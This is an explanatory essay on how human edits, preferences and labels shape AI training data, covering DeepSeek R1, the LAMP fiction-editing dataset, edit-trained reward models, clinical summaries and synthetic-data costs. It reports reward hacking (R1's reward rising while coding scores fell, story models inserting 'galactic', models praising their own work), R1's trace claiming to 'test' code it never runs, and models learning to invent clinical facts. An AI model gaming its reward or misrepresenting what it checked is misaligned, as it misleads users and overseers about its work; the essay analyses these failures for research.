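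In the run without the language-consistency reward, the model had already learned from DeepSeek's cleaned-up examples, but language mixing came back anyway. Editing the data gave reinforcement learning a readable starting point, but keeping the model readable required a change to the reward. Any other quality added by editing would probably also fade during reinforcement learning if the reward ignored it.

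The fix also had limits. All the questions used for reinforcement learning were in Chinese or English, and R1 may reason and reply in English when someone asks in a third language. The choice of language may also affect more than readability. When Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 moral and cultural questions, it reasoned for longer in English than in Chinese and expressed different values in the two languages. They changed the language of both the question and the reasoning, so we can't tell from their experiment which made the difference.

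### A rising reward and falling coding scores

No program can check the answers to general requests, such as creative writing, so DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs, with V3 choosing the better response in each. V3 judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and the team dropped pairs without a clear winner. The team also made sure that the winning responses weren't longer overall than the losing ones.

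Training against this reward model still led to reward hacking, with the reward rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. The over-optimised Reddit summaries showed the same divergence, but here a second metric revealed it. Guo and colleagues attributed the problem to biases or errors in the reward model, and they used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. The falling coding score was a useful warning, but it didn't identify which bias the model had exploited.

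R1's best scores deserve some caution for a related reason. In the final round, its ArenaHard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 and its AlpacaEval score from 62.1 to 87.6. But V3 judged the preference pairs using a prompt in ArenaHard's own format, so R1 had in effect been trained to meet the benchmark's criteria, even though a different model, GPT-4 Turbo, judged the benchmark itself. Some of the gain was probably real, because people also liked R1's responses. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous responses, R1 was in joint first place on 24 January 2025, after an adjustment for style and length.

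### Whether readable reasoning is better

DeepSeek said its reasons for the conversational style were "primarily product-driven". R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun, while R1 more often writes "I", and the team believed that users find first-person reasoning more intuitive and engaging. DeepSeek also acknowledged that such patterns "may elicit unwarranted trust from users", and that the vivid style mainly reflects its own engineering choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence. DeepSeek deserves credit for saying so, but few of R1's users will have read the warning, because it appears in the supplement to a technical paper.

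Part of the repair is an improvement, because people can check only what they can read. A trace in one language, followed by an explanation, gives them much more to check than R1-Zero's output did, and it also helps reviewers looking for harmful content. R1 writes the trace first, and every token of the answer depends on the text before it, so editing the traces changed how R1 works as well as how it presents its work. The reasons stated in a trace still may not be the ones that determined the answer.

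The "I" and the "Hmm" are harder to defend. In the published Python example, the trace includes "Let me test this logic", followed by a description of what each line of code should do, ending with "That should work". The model doesn't run any code. The solution is correct, and programmers often check simple code in their heads, but a reader who takes "test" literally will trust the solution more than they should.

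Marjanović and colleagues found wider evidence that R1's phrasing doesn't reliably show what it is doing. R1 often returned to approaches it had already considered, which they call rumination, and its repeated checks could lack variety. A line that sounds like a second thought may therefore add no new check. On maths problems, accuracy fell once a trace passed a certain length, which varied by problem. R1 wrote longer traces for sentences that people find hard to process, which looks human, but it also wrote long, looping traces for simple control sentences. They studied the finished model, so their results can't show whether the human edits made any of this worse.

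One could test the edits by showing people solutions in both styles, some of them wrong, and asking which ones to reject. The rewritten style helps if people catch more errors with it, but does harm, even if it is pleasant to read, if it makes them more confident in right and wrong solutions alike. Until someone runs that test, the single language and the added explanation look like improvements, and the first-person voice looks mostly like a way to appeal to users.

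### How DeepSeek prepares such data now

Human rewriting has a much smaller role in DeepSeek's later reports. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model that scored 93.1 per cent on the 2025 AIME. The team trained separate specialist models for areas such as maths, programming and web search, then used them to write the training data for the final model. The team kept the language reward. It also wanted the model to use tools while reasoning, but had no examples that combined the two. Rather than hire people to write some, it wrote prompts that told a model to do both. The model did so only occasionally, but often enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

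*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the team trained more than ten specialist models for the next generation and combined them differently. The final model writes its own attempts, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialists, so there is no fixed set of finished answers at this stage for an editor to correct. On tasks that are hard to check, the model also learned to grade responses against written criteria, which needed "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". But in its model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) says that its research team produces question-and-answer pairs for training "manually or automatically", without giving the share of each.

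*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline for coding tasks in which AI agents do even the inspection. Some agents build a task, others attempt it, and another reads the attempts, looking for factual errors, tests that don't match the task description, and openings for reward hacking. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the task and sends it back for checking. DeepSeek's employees submit cases in which the model failed, and the pipeline turns them into new training tasks. Unlike R1's annotators, these employees don't show the model how to write.

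V4.1-Flash's reward also includes a penalty for long reasoning, which is larger when the user asks for less effort. The penalty depends only on the number of tokens, so the model can reduce it equally by using a more direct argument or by cutting the old argument down to cryptic notes. Shorter traces could therefore become hard to read again, even though they use a single language.

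## Professional writers editing machine prose

DeepSeek never measured its annotators' rewriting separately from the other changes it made. Edited fiction shows more clearly what people change in machine-written text. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) hired professional writers to edit paragraphs by language models, and kept the text before and after every edit. They named the collection LAMP, for "Language model Authored, Manually Polished".

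The team started with published paragraphs, about three quarters of them from *New Yorker* fiction and the rest from travel, food, personal and advice writing. GPT-4o turned each one into a question, such as what a woman called Becky does when she is too keyed up to be hungry. Three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, then each answered about a third of the 1,057 questions, writing one paragraph of around 200 words per question. The team instructed them to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

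Eight writers edited a first batch and described each fault in their own words, and the team merged their 50 labels into seven categories. Eighteen writers, who all had or were studying for a master's degree in creative writing, then edited the full set. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph.

| Fault | Share of edits | Example from a model's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% | "the sky seemed to hover" |
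| Poor sentence structure | 20% | "his words slurring together like a sloppy melody" |
| Unnecessary exposition | 18% | "a silent reminder of everything it once meant" |
| Cliché | 17% | "her mind a whirlpool of restless thoughts" |
| Purple prose | part of the other 17% | "confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park" |
| Lack of specificity and detail | part of the other 17% | "Her irritation slowly morphed into a strange, disconnected calm" |
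| Inconsistent tense | part of the other 17% | "began to drift", which the writer changed to "drifted" |

The writers didn't know which model had written what, and the quality scores they gave the three models didn't differ significantly. All three models had the same habits. The word "unspoken", for example, appeared in about 15 per cent of the machine-written paragraphs. A single use is harmless, so an editor working on one paragraph has little reason to remove it.

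### Blind rankings of writers' and models' edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues also had the models edit their own drafts. A model first listed the faulty passages, then rewrote each one after seeing 25 examples of how the writers had fixed that kind of fault. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of 200 paragraphs: the draft, the writer's edit and the model's edit. Three of them ranked each set without knowing which version was which, and none ranked a paragraph they had seen before.

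The writers' edits had an average rank of 1.5, the models' edits 2.0 and the drafts 2.5. The writers' edits ranked first 65 per cent of the time, and the drafts ranked last 60 per cent of the time.

For half of the paragraphs, the model rewrote passages that a writer had already marked. Its edits ranked no higher than when it had to find the faults itself, which suggests that models were weaker at rewriting a bad passage than at finding one. They were good at simplifying purple prose but bad at adding detail. A writer expanded the sentence about "disconnected calm" with the thought that the noise meant "she wasn't the only one awake at this hour". The model added a thumping sound, "lulling her into a trance-like state".

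### One edit, three training signals

In the paragraph about Becky, the model's draft begins "Becky's mind races, her thoughts a tangled mess of worries and what-ifs." The writer changed this to "Becky's mind races with anxiety." The world outside her window continues "its relentless march forward" in the draft and "in its ordinary way" in the edit. The writer also added a sentence, "It was the right impulse", after Becky looks for a book to read.

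The simplest use of the edit is imitation, in which the developer fine-tunes a model on the question and the writer's version. Four of that version's thirteen sentences are unchanged from the model's draft, and the fine-tuned model learns to write those too, including "The knot in her stomach loosens, ever so slightly", which is surely a cliché.

A preference pair also tells the model what the writer rejected. The edit is the better response and the draft is the worse one. For this pair, the loss that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimises is

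loss = −log σ( β × [ log( p(edit) / p₀(edit) ) − log( p(draft) / p₀(draft) ) ] )

Here p is a paragraph's probability under the model in training, p₀ is its probability under the frozen copy, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A larger β keeps the model closer to the copy, because a smaller change in the probabilities then brings the loss near zero.

At the start of training, the model and its copy are identical, so both inner terms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the edit's term to 2 and lowers the draft's to −3, the difference is 5, σ(0.1 × 5) is about 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47.

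A paragraph's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, each given the text before it. Both versions open with "Becky's mind races", so those tokens cancel exactly. The versions first differ where the writer replaced a comma with "with". Later sentences that the writer left alone nearly cancel too, so the training signal comes mostly from the words the writer changed.

The same overlap worsens the problem that Meta's extra loss term was partly meant to prevent. When two texts share most of their words, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's. Terms of −5 for the edit and −10 for the draft give the same loss of 0.47, even though the edit has become about 150 times less likely.

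The third use is to train a reward model. The model can learn from the pair by predicting which paragraph is the edited one. It can also learn from scores, because LAMP's writers rated each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. For a paragraph about waiting in a car during a rainstorm, the score rose from 3.3 to 7.0, with both figures adjusted for how harshly each writer marked. Scores are useful because an edited paragraph can be better than the draft and still be poor, which the pair alone doesn't show.

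Another possible score is the amount of editing. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) propose training the model to reduce it, which would let developers learn from corrections that users of writing assistants already make. In LAMP, however, the correlation between the amount of editing and the writer's score for the draft was only −0.31. Some editors rework paragraphs that are already good, and a bad paragraph can sometimes be fixed with a single cut.

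Misra and colleagues also compared imitation with DPO, using a language model with hidden preferences to play the user. Their theory predicts that imitation works well when edits turn a response into exactly what the user wants, and that DPO works better when edits go only part of the way. For summaries, the untrained model needed about 0.95 word changes per word of its response. Imitation reduced this to 0.54 after training on complete edits, but only to 0.93 after training on partial ones. DPO reached 0.83 on partial edits, but 1.08 on complete ones, which is worse than no training. Adding the two losses gave 0.21 and 0.36. For emails, DPO alone did about as well as the combination on complete edits and clearly better on partial ones, so the best method depended on the task.

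### A reward model trained on edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on an enlarged LAMP with 1,282 pairs. Each of the 1,000 training pairs became four examples: two that compared the versions, one in each order, and two that gave a single version with its score. Their best reward model started from ModernBERT-Large, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. They compared it with LLM judges and with Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, on five sets of paired texts. They measured the percentage of correct choices, for which guessing would give 50.

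| Texts compared | Edit-trained reward model | o3 | GPT-4o | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published authors and machine imitations of them | 99.8 | 67.7 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Short stories by people and models, ranked by experts | 80.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| LAMP drafts and edits, ranked by writers | 72.6 | 41.4 | 37.8 | 56.5 |
| Celebrated authors and student writers imitating them | 67.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
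| Model responses, with votes from the public | 51.0 | 59.6 | 55.4 | 48.4 |
| Average | 74.3 | 64.3 | 40.9 | 65.0 |

The reward model's ten-point lead over o3 comes entirely from two of the five sets. In the set that compares published authors with machine imitations, the team counted the published author's text as better without having anyone judge it. Pangram, which detects machine text, chose correctly every time, so a model can get full marks on this set without being able to judge writing. Without that set, the reward model averages 67.9 and o3 63.5.

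The LAMP result is better evidence. Writers ranked texts that had all begun as machine drafts. Both LLM judges did worse than guessing, so a developer who used either as a reward signal would probably have trained a model towards prose these writers disliked. Both judges are now old, and current models may do better.

The team then used the edits to improve new drafts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on LAMP to edit in three steps:

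1. List the faulty passages in the draft.
2. Write a replacement for each one.
3. Put the replacements into the draft.

For each of 100 drafts, the fine-tuned model produced 20 edited versions, and the team discarded any that the reward model scored below the draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, the highest-scoring version and another version chosen at random. The average ranks were 2.26 for the draft, 2.09 for the random version and 1.58 for the highest-scoring one, so most of the improvement came from choosing among the edits.

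When the reward model scored two versions within half a point of each other, writers agreed with its choice only 55 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 80 per cent when the gap was more than three points. In one example, about a novelist remembering a dead father, the score rose from 3.30 for the draft to 6.84 for the best edit. In the draft's last sentence, the father's belief "remains a compass". The edit ends "I swear I can still hear him now", which is plainer but hardly more original. The writers didn't compare any of these versions with a human edit, and Chakrabarty and colleagues concede that the results are still far from expert writing.

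### Marking faults and letting a model fix them

People can guide an edit without writing it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked people to mark the passages they liked or disliked in long answers about reviews, news and other documents, and to tick their reasons. Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the answers, then revised one disliked passage at a time. Each version and the next formed a preference pair that differed by one edit. The 277 marked answers produced 1,303 pairs.

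Four people compared the trained models' answers, and the team converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model rated *D* points above another has an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) against it.

| What the model trained on | Elo rating from people |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1383 |
| Imitation of the fully revised answers | 1377 |
| Ordinary A/B pairs, where people chose between two answers | 1465 |
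| Pairs of an original answer and its first edit | 1525 |
| Pairs of an original answer and its full revision | 1612 |
| Pairs of each step and the next | 1634 |

The pairs with only the first edit beat ordinary A/B pairs by 60 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 59 per cent. Human judges made 263 comparisons in the whole study, so this lead could be due to chance, although an LLM judge found a nearly identical lead in 2,898 comparisons. The full stepwise method led by 169 points, an expected win rate of 73 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for that lead is 4 to 247 points, which barely excludes zero.

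Training a model to imitate the revised answers had no benefit, but training it further on pairs of those answers and the originals added 235 points. In this study, nearly all the value of a revision came from its contrast with the original. Marking the answers added little time. People took 455 seconds to read, mark and compare two answers, and 419 seconds just to compare them.

DPO was unreliable on the stepwise pairs, and training could collapse completely. So CH-Wang and colleagues used a variant of the loss designed for pairs of very similar texts.

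### An editing model that copied its input

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected feedback and edits for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* from more than 7,000 people in over 80 countries. Some wrote feedback on models' responses to general, scientific, coding and multilingual requests, and others edited the responses to follow that feedback. The team trained one model to write feedback and used 14,461 edited responses to train another to edit.

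After imitation training, the editing model returned about 30 per cent of responses unchanged, even when the feedback identified clear faults. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training loss, which counts every token. If a person changes 20 tokens in a 400-token response, a model that copies the original already predicts most of the edited version correctly, so copying is easy to learn.

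To fix this, the team trained a reward model on pairs that ranked a good edit above either the unedited original or a bad edit. The bad edits came from early in the project, when annotators often ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Their edits tended to shorten the response, and NVIDIA points out that deleting text is easier than writing it. Reinforcement learning against this reward model stopped the copying.

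The benchmark scores barely reflected the repair. The Arena Hard score rose from 86.4 to 87.0, well within its margin of error of about 1.5 points, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 64.4 to 62.8. A developer who looked only at these scores might have kept the model that did nothing for three responses in ten.

The full system generated several drafts, wrote feedback on each, edited them and picked the best result. It scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, against 85.0 for the original model alone. In a small test, people judged its response better on 16 prompts, worse on 7 and about the same on 21. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9 per cent of the time.

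### Whose taste the edits carry

All of LAMP's editors had trained in creative writing, and most of the questions came from one magazine's fiction, so a model trained on their edits may simply learn the taste of American writing programmes.

The writers' tastes differed, though, and they seem to have agreed more about what was wrong than about how to fix it. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, and one made 9.4 edits per paragraph while the others made about 6. On a scale where 1 is complete overlap, the passages they marked overlapped by 0.57. This fell to 0.23 when the team also required the fault categories to match. All three objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but two called it a cliché and the other called it unnecessary exposition. One writer deleted it, one changed it to "The numbers stared back", and one had the numbers "barreling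 over one another".

The three judges' blind rankings had an agreement score (Kendall's W) of 0.505, where 1 is perfect agreement and three people ranking at random would average 0.33. By the standard conversion, the average correlation between two judges' rankings was only about 0.26. The preference for edited text was still clear across 600 rankings, but the judges came from the same group as the editors, so the result can't show that other readers would agree.

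The public votes suggest that many wouldn't. The reward model trained on edits scored 51 per cent on those comparisons, close to chance, while o3 scored nearly 60. The votes are noisy, but o3's score shows that they contain some preference the reward model missed.

For a later version of the reward model, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors and 80 published paragraphs by writing students to the training data. They gave every paragraph in the first group a score of 10 and every paragraph in the second 7.5. The new model rated other work by celebrated authors at a median of 8.9, and language models' writing at between 4.8 and 6.6 when prompts gave little detail. Those gaps may be real, but the researchers had assumed that prestigious writing was better when they set the scores.

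A larger and more varied group doesn't remove the problem. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately on which of two answers was better, and hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. NVIDIA collected feedback from three to five people per response and kept the three who agreed most, because outliers had often been mistaken. This removes errors, but it also removes some unusual but reasonable preferences. The taste in LAMP might suit a literary magazine, but it would be an odd default for a general chatbot.

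### Training against an edit-trained reward model

A reward model trained on edits can't learn to prefer one subject to another, because the draft and the edit share a subject, a plot and many of their words. But it can still learn to reward whatever the edits have in common. LAMP's writers deleted text more than twice as often as they inserted it. They were always trying to improve the paragraph, so the data contains no examples of good prose deliberately spoiled by cutting too much. When the team applied the writers' edits one at a time, the median reward rose by 0.2 with each edit. A model trained hard to maximize that reward might keep removing images and detail long after a good editor would have stopped.

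The published test was too mild to settle the question, because choosing the best of 20 versions corresponds to a distance of *d* ≈ 1.4 in the notation of Gao and colleagues, which is less than the distance for the best of 32.

NVIDIA did use reinforcement learning. After that training, its editing model added an average of 415 characters to a response, up from 85. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to the model no longer copying responses unchanged. But if it had edited the 30 per cent it used to copy in the same way as the rest, the average would have risen only to about 120. In the reward model's training pairs, good edits were on average 33 characters longer than the originals and 155 longer than the bad edits. The reward model may therefore have learned to favour longer edits, and the editing model may have learned to write them.

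Reward models trained on other kinds of writing data have failed in more obvious ways. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a model that began adding explanations and praise of its own work to its responses when trained with one of these reward models. These additions averaged 417 of the 1,872 units of length in each response, compared with 125 of 1,251 for a model trained by imitation.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a recent Qwen model against a reward model built from people's choices between stories. The reward kept rising, but the score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

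They also tried to repair a reward model for counselling replies by adding about 15,000 pairs that resemble edit pairs. Each had two replies to the same patient, one good and one with a known fault. The reward model's accuracy rose only from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent, and the model in training exploited mostly new faults.

In a different method that worked better, a second language model read 32 outputs every five training steps, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and wrote a penalty if it found a new one. With these penalties, the story-writing model finished at 60.5 instead of 54.8. The method can't prevent a bad habit from starting, because the second model has to see it in several outputs before it can write a penalty.

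## When human edits and labels help less than expected

A doctor editing a hospital summary may add a test result that is true of the patient but missing from the notes the model was given. A model trained on that edit can learn to make up test results. This problem doesn't arise when an editor adds a sentence to a short story, because the addition can't be false.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, estimated how common these edits are. They used 30,000 notes that a commercial product had drafted from recordings of medical appointments, along with clinicians' edited versions. A language model flagged 57 per cent of the notes as containing at least one change that the product's input didn't support. One of the researchers checked 20 notes and agreed with 80 per cent of the flags, which puts the estimate at about 45 per cent. With so few checked, the true share could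 be from about a third to just over half, and the calculation ignores any unsupported changes that the language model missed. Even a third would be a lot. The clinicians had good reason to make these changes, since they had examined the patient, talked to colleagues or seen a later result.

### Training pairs built from real summaries

Edits like these aren't public, so the team built a substitute from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. They took 5,821 hospital stays and had three small models (Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) read each patient's earlier notes and draft the part of the discharge summary that describes the stay. GPT-5.5 first changed the facts in each draft to match a clinician's summary of the same stay, then changed the layout and style.

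GPT-5.5, rather than a clinician, edited the drafts used in training, but every fact it added came from a clinician's summary. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits, called them all reasonable and found none that departed from the summary. The simulated edits are probably heavier than real ones, though. They nearly tripled the average length of Qwen's drafts, from 107 words to 305, and a busy doctor is unlikely to add that much before signing a note.

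### How a true fact can teach a model to invent

Suppose the notes for 100 patients with urinary infections all list the culture results as pending. The clinicians saw the results later, and their summaries name the bacterium, which was *E. coli* in 60 cases. Nothing in the notes shows which 60 patients had it, so the training loss is lowest when the model gives *E. coli* a probability of 60 per cent. Jeong and colleagues generated summaries by always taking the most probable token, so a model trained this way would write *E. coli* for all 100 patients and be wrong about 40 of them, even though every summary it learned from was correct.

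Preference pairs may not help, because the version that names the bacterium is still marked as better. The difficult edits for Misra and colleagues were those that fell short of what the user wanted, whereas the edits here go beyond what the model could have written itself.

The retailer answering customers' emails could have the same problem. An employee who looks up a parcel and changes "soon" to "on Thursday" improves the email, but unless the model is also given the tracking page, it will learn to make up delivery days.

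### Tagging and undoing edits

To address this, the team used GPT-5.5 again, this time as an edit tagger. It compared each draft with its edited version and the patient's notes, and split the changes into "atomic edits", each the smallest change that serves a single purpose. It labelled each edit as clinical or non-clinical, and as something most clinicians would do or a personal preference. It also labelled clinical edits as grounded if the notes supported them and ungrounded if they didn't.

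Experts agreed with the tagger on whether the change was clinical for 18 of 24 edits, and on whether it was grounded for 75 to 80 per cent. They agreed on personal preference for 13 of 25, about what a coin toss would give.

One filter undid the ungrounded edits, deleting added facts and restoring the draft's wording. A stricter filter also undid personal edits. If a clinician removed a false statement based on information that isn't in the notes, filtering can restore the statement, and the model then trains on its own mistake. The groundedness scores may not show this problem.

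The team fine-tuned all three models to imitate the edited summaries, with and without the filters. For Qwen, they also tried undoing only some of the ungrounded edits.

| Ungrounded edits undone | Overlap with clinicians' medical terms (0 to 1) | Claims supported by the notes | Accuracy score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.253 | 90% | 3.4 |
| None | 0.380 | 75% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.382 | 78% | 2.2 |
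| 50% | 0.372 | 81% | 2.4 |
| 75% | 0.376 | 83% | 2.7 |
| All | 0.371 | 88% | 3.3 |

Training on the unfiltered edits made Qwen's summaries much more like the clinicians' but also much less reliable. A developer who looked only at the overlap score would have missed the drop in reliability. Groundedness also fell significantly for the other two models, on all three of the team's measures. Training on filtered edits kept nearly all of the gain in overlap, partly because the team had removed unsupported claims from the reference summaries before comparing.

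Undoing three quarters of the ungrounded edits recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. Filtering does tolerate moderate tagging errors, as the team concludes from the steady improvement, but a tagger that misses one ungrounded edit in four would miss about half of the possible gain.

The percentages also understate the increase in unsupported claims, because the trained models wrote longer summaries. Qwen's summaries averaged 109 words before training, 280 after training on unfiltered edits and 220 after training on grounded ones. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the model trained on unfiltered edits made about six times as many unsupported claims per summary as the untrained model. The model trained on grounded edits still made more than twice as many, and a doctor has to find and remove each one.

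Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays. In eight stays, they judged the unfiltered model's summary less well grounded than the untrained model's. The summary from the model trained on grounded edits was better in three, equal in six and worse in one. With the stricter filter, the summary was better in five and worse in four. Ten stays are enough to confirm the unfiltered model's large drop but not to rank the filters.

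Training on the clinicians' own summaries, which GPT-5.5 hadn't touched, also reduced groundedness for all three models, so the harm doesn't depend on GPT-5.5 having simulated the edits. The remedy may depend more on GPT-5.5, which also tagged and filtered the edits. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering instead, Qwen's accuracy score recovered to only about 2.9. MIMIC-III may also lack some notes that the clinicians had, in which case some of the "ungrounded" facts were in the patient's real record.

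### The price of a human choice

Expert review is expensive. The nurse practitioners who reviewed the 25 simulated edits made 75 judgements in 22.5 hours, an average of 18 minutes each. If they had been paid $1.30 per judgement, the price Banerjee and colleagues assume for one human preference pair, they would have earned $4.33 an hour.

The $1.30 estimate is for much quicker work, from an earlier project in which crowd workers tried to make models misbehave. It is roughly the workers' total pay, at least $60,000, divided by the number of examples. For the synthetic pairs, Banerjee and colleagues added up the computing charges, nearly all of which were for judging. For the helpfulness data, generating the conversations cost $15.56, and having a language model vote 32 times on each pair cost $1,052.67.

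That is about one cent per pair, so $1,000 buys about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs but only 769 human ones. The team spent equal amounts on each kind, from $100 to $1,000, and added a budget of $13,000 for human data only. They fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on the better response in each pair, then trained them on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization. An LLM judge compared each model's responses with reference responses from the test set.

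A few hundred dollars of synthetic data got the models most of the way to their best win rates, but more could make them worse. At $1,000, Olmo-3-7B's win rate on helpfulness had fallen from 88 to 79 per cent, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence had risen from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. Anyone reading a page of its responses would notice the unfinished sentences.

Spending the same sums on human data barely improved the models. At $13,000, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo, and on summaries it never matched the best synthetic result. Qwen's win rate at first fell from 41 to 20 per cent after 230 human examples, and it returned to its starting level only after about 6,000.

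Human preference data can also be bad. Models trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes performed worse than they had before that training, and cleaning the data didn't fix this. People vote for jokes, and early comments get seen more. HelpSteer3, the better human source, came from annotators who compared responses using written guidelines.

### What the judge could and couldn't measure

The two researchers who checked the judge agreed with each other on 60 per cent of the summary comparisons, which sounds better than it is, because two people choosing at random between two summaries would agree about half the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

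κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each kept their overall habits (such as choosing the first summary 55 per cent of the time) but ignored the text. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For the summaries,

κ = (0.60 − 0.494) / (1 − 0.494) = 0.21

The two had a κ of 0.58 on helpfulness. Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer nearly always wins. The main judge and a newer, larger one agreed on 84 per cent of helpfulness comparisons, but their κ was only 0.44, because two judges who mostly picked the same side without reading would have agreed about 71 per cent of the time.

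With only 50 comparisons, the κ for summaries could plausibly lie anywhere from just below 0 to nearly 0.5, so it's hard to say whether the two researchers shared any standard. Random disagreement alone couldn't have produced the win for synthetic data, though, because random errors pull every win rate towards 50 per cent without changing the order. If a judge made random errors on 20 per cent of comparisons, a true win rate of 70 per cent would show up as 62 per cent.

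A more worrying problem is that the judge was probably biased toward short summaries. Its instructions made conciseness a condition for winning and used coverage and accuracy mostly to break ties. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, while those trained on human data averaged 213. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the shorter outputs count against length as an explanation. That makes sense for helpfulness, where LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, but the summary instructions favour shorter ones. The two researchers labelled with the same instructions, so their labels couldn't have exposed the bias. Still, brevity can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on a mixture of the two sources wrote the shortest summaries, at 37 tokens, and did worse than the purely synthetic ones.

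The comparison also changes both the labeler and the summaries being labeled. The human data consists of people's choices among the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected in 2020, many of them written by models of that time. The synthetic data consists of a newer model's choices among a newer model's summaries. If the newer summaries are better, the synthetic data would win even with equally good labels. Having people label the same synthetic pairs would have separated the two effects. No arm had people edit the synthetic text, so the result applies only to paying people to choose between summaries and doesn't show how much their rewriting would help.

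Mixing human and synthetic pairs didn't combine their strengths. For Llama's summaries, every mixture scored between 52 and 56 per cent, compared with 59 for human data alone and 72 for synthetic data alone. But the team only tried spending 95 to 99 per cent of a $13,000 budget on human data. For helpfulness, that meant 9,500 to 9,900 human pairs and about 13,000 to 64,000 synthetic ones. They didn't try adding a few hundred human pairs to a cheap synthetic set, which is probably what most developers would want to do.

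### When 125 human examples were enough

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) replaced human-written training examples with ones written by GPT-3.5, keeping the size of the training set fixed. The tasks were fact verification, in which a model decides whether a text supports a claim, and answering questions about a text. Replacing up to 90 per cent of the human examples usually did little damage, and performance dropped sharply only as the last 10 per cent were replaced. With 5,000 examples in total, having 125 written by people (2.5 per cent) was reliably better than having none.

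This result and the mixing result come from studies with very different designs, so they may not conflict. Ashok and May's human examples were claims, questions and answers with labels, while Banerjee and colleagues paid people to choose between two responses. Ashok and May scored models against human-written test sets, by accuracy or by word overlap with a human answer, and used no LLM judge. A few human examples can teach a model what scores well on those tests. GPT-3.5's questions and answers, for instance, were longer than people's and copied more wording from the source text. For fact verification, human data still helped when the test came from a different dataset, so the model learned more from it than the quirks of a single dataset.

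The designs also differ on price. Ashok and May gave human and synthetic examples equal weight, but estimated how many extra synthetic examples would match the gain from 200 human ones. At $1.30 each, the 200 human examples would cost $260.

| Dataset | Median number of synthetic examples needed | Cost at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact verification) | 237 | $2 |
| ROPES (question answering) | 6,006 | $60 |
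| WANLI (whether one sentence supports another) | 16,905 | $169 |
| FairyTaleQA (questions about stories) | 36,901 | $369 |

At these borrowed prices, the human examples are better value than synthetic ones only for FairyTaleQA. Writing a question and answer probably costs more than picking one of two responses, which would favor synthetic data even more. So the two studies agree more than their headlines suggest.

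The largest estimates are uncertain, however. They assume that performance keeps rising with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic data, and for FairyTaleQA the average estimate is 281,951, nearly eight times the median. If synthetic data stops helping, as it did for Banerjee and colleagues, no amount of it would match the human examples. Ashok and May lean towards this interpretation. A developer who needs the last few points of accuracy might then have to pay for human examples, however many synthetic examples each one is estimated to be worth.

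### Correcting a label or dropping the example

People can also repair a synthetic dataset without writing anything. Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, used GPT-3 to write texts for given labels, such as a film review with positive sentiment, and trained small classifiers on them. To make the texts more varied, they sampled more randomly and discouraged words GPT-3 had already used a lot. This also produced more texts that didn't fit their labels.

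Replacing the wrong labels raised the classifiers' average accuracy by 14.4 percentage points. Making the texts more varied added 9.4 points without corrected labels and 17.8 with them, presumably because an unusual review is useful only if its label is right.

Those corrections came from the study's "oracle" rather than from people. For most tasks, the oracle was a classifier trained on the original, real dataset. The 14.4 points are therefore roughly what near-perfect, tireless annotators could achieve. In a smaller version, the oracle corrected only 180 texts, and simple classifiers trained on those texts corrected the rest. This was enough for the final classifiers to outperform GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt.

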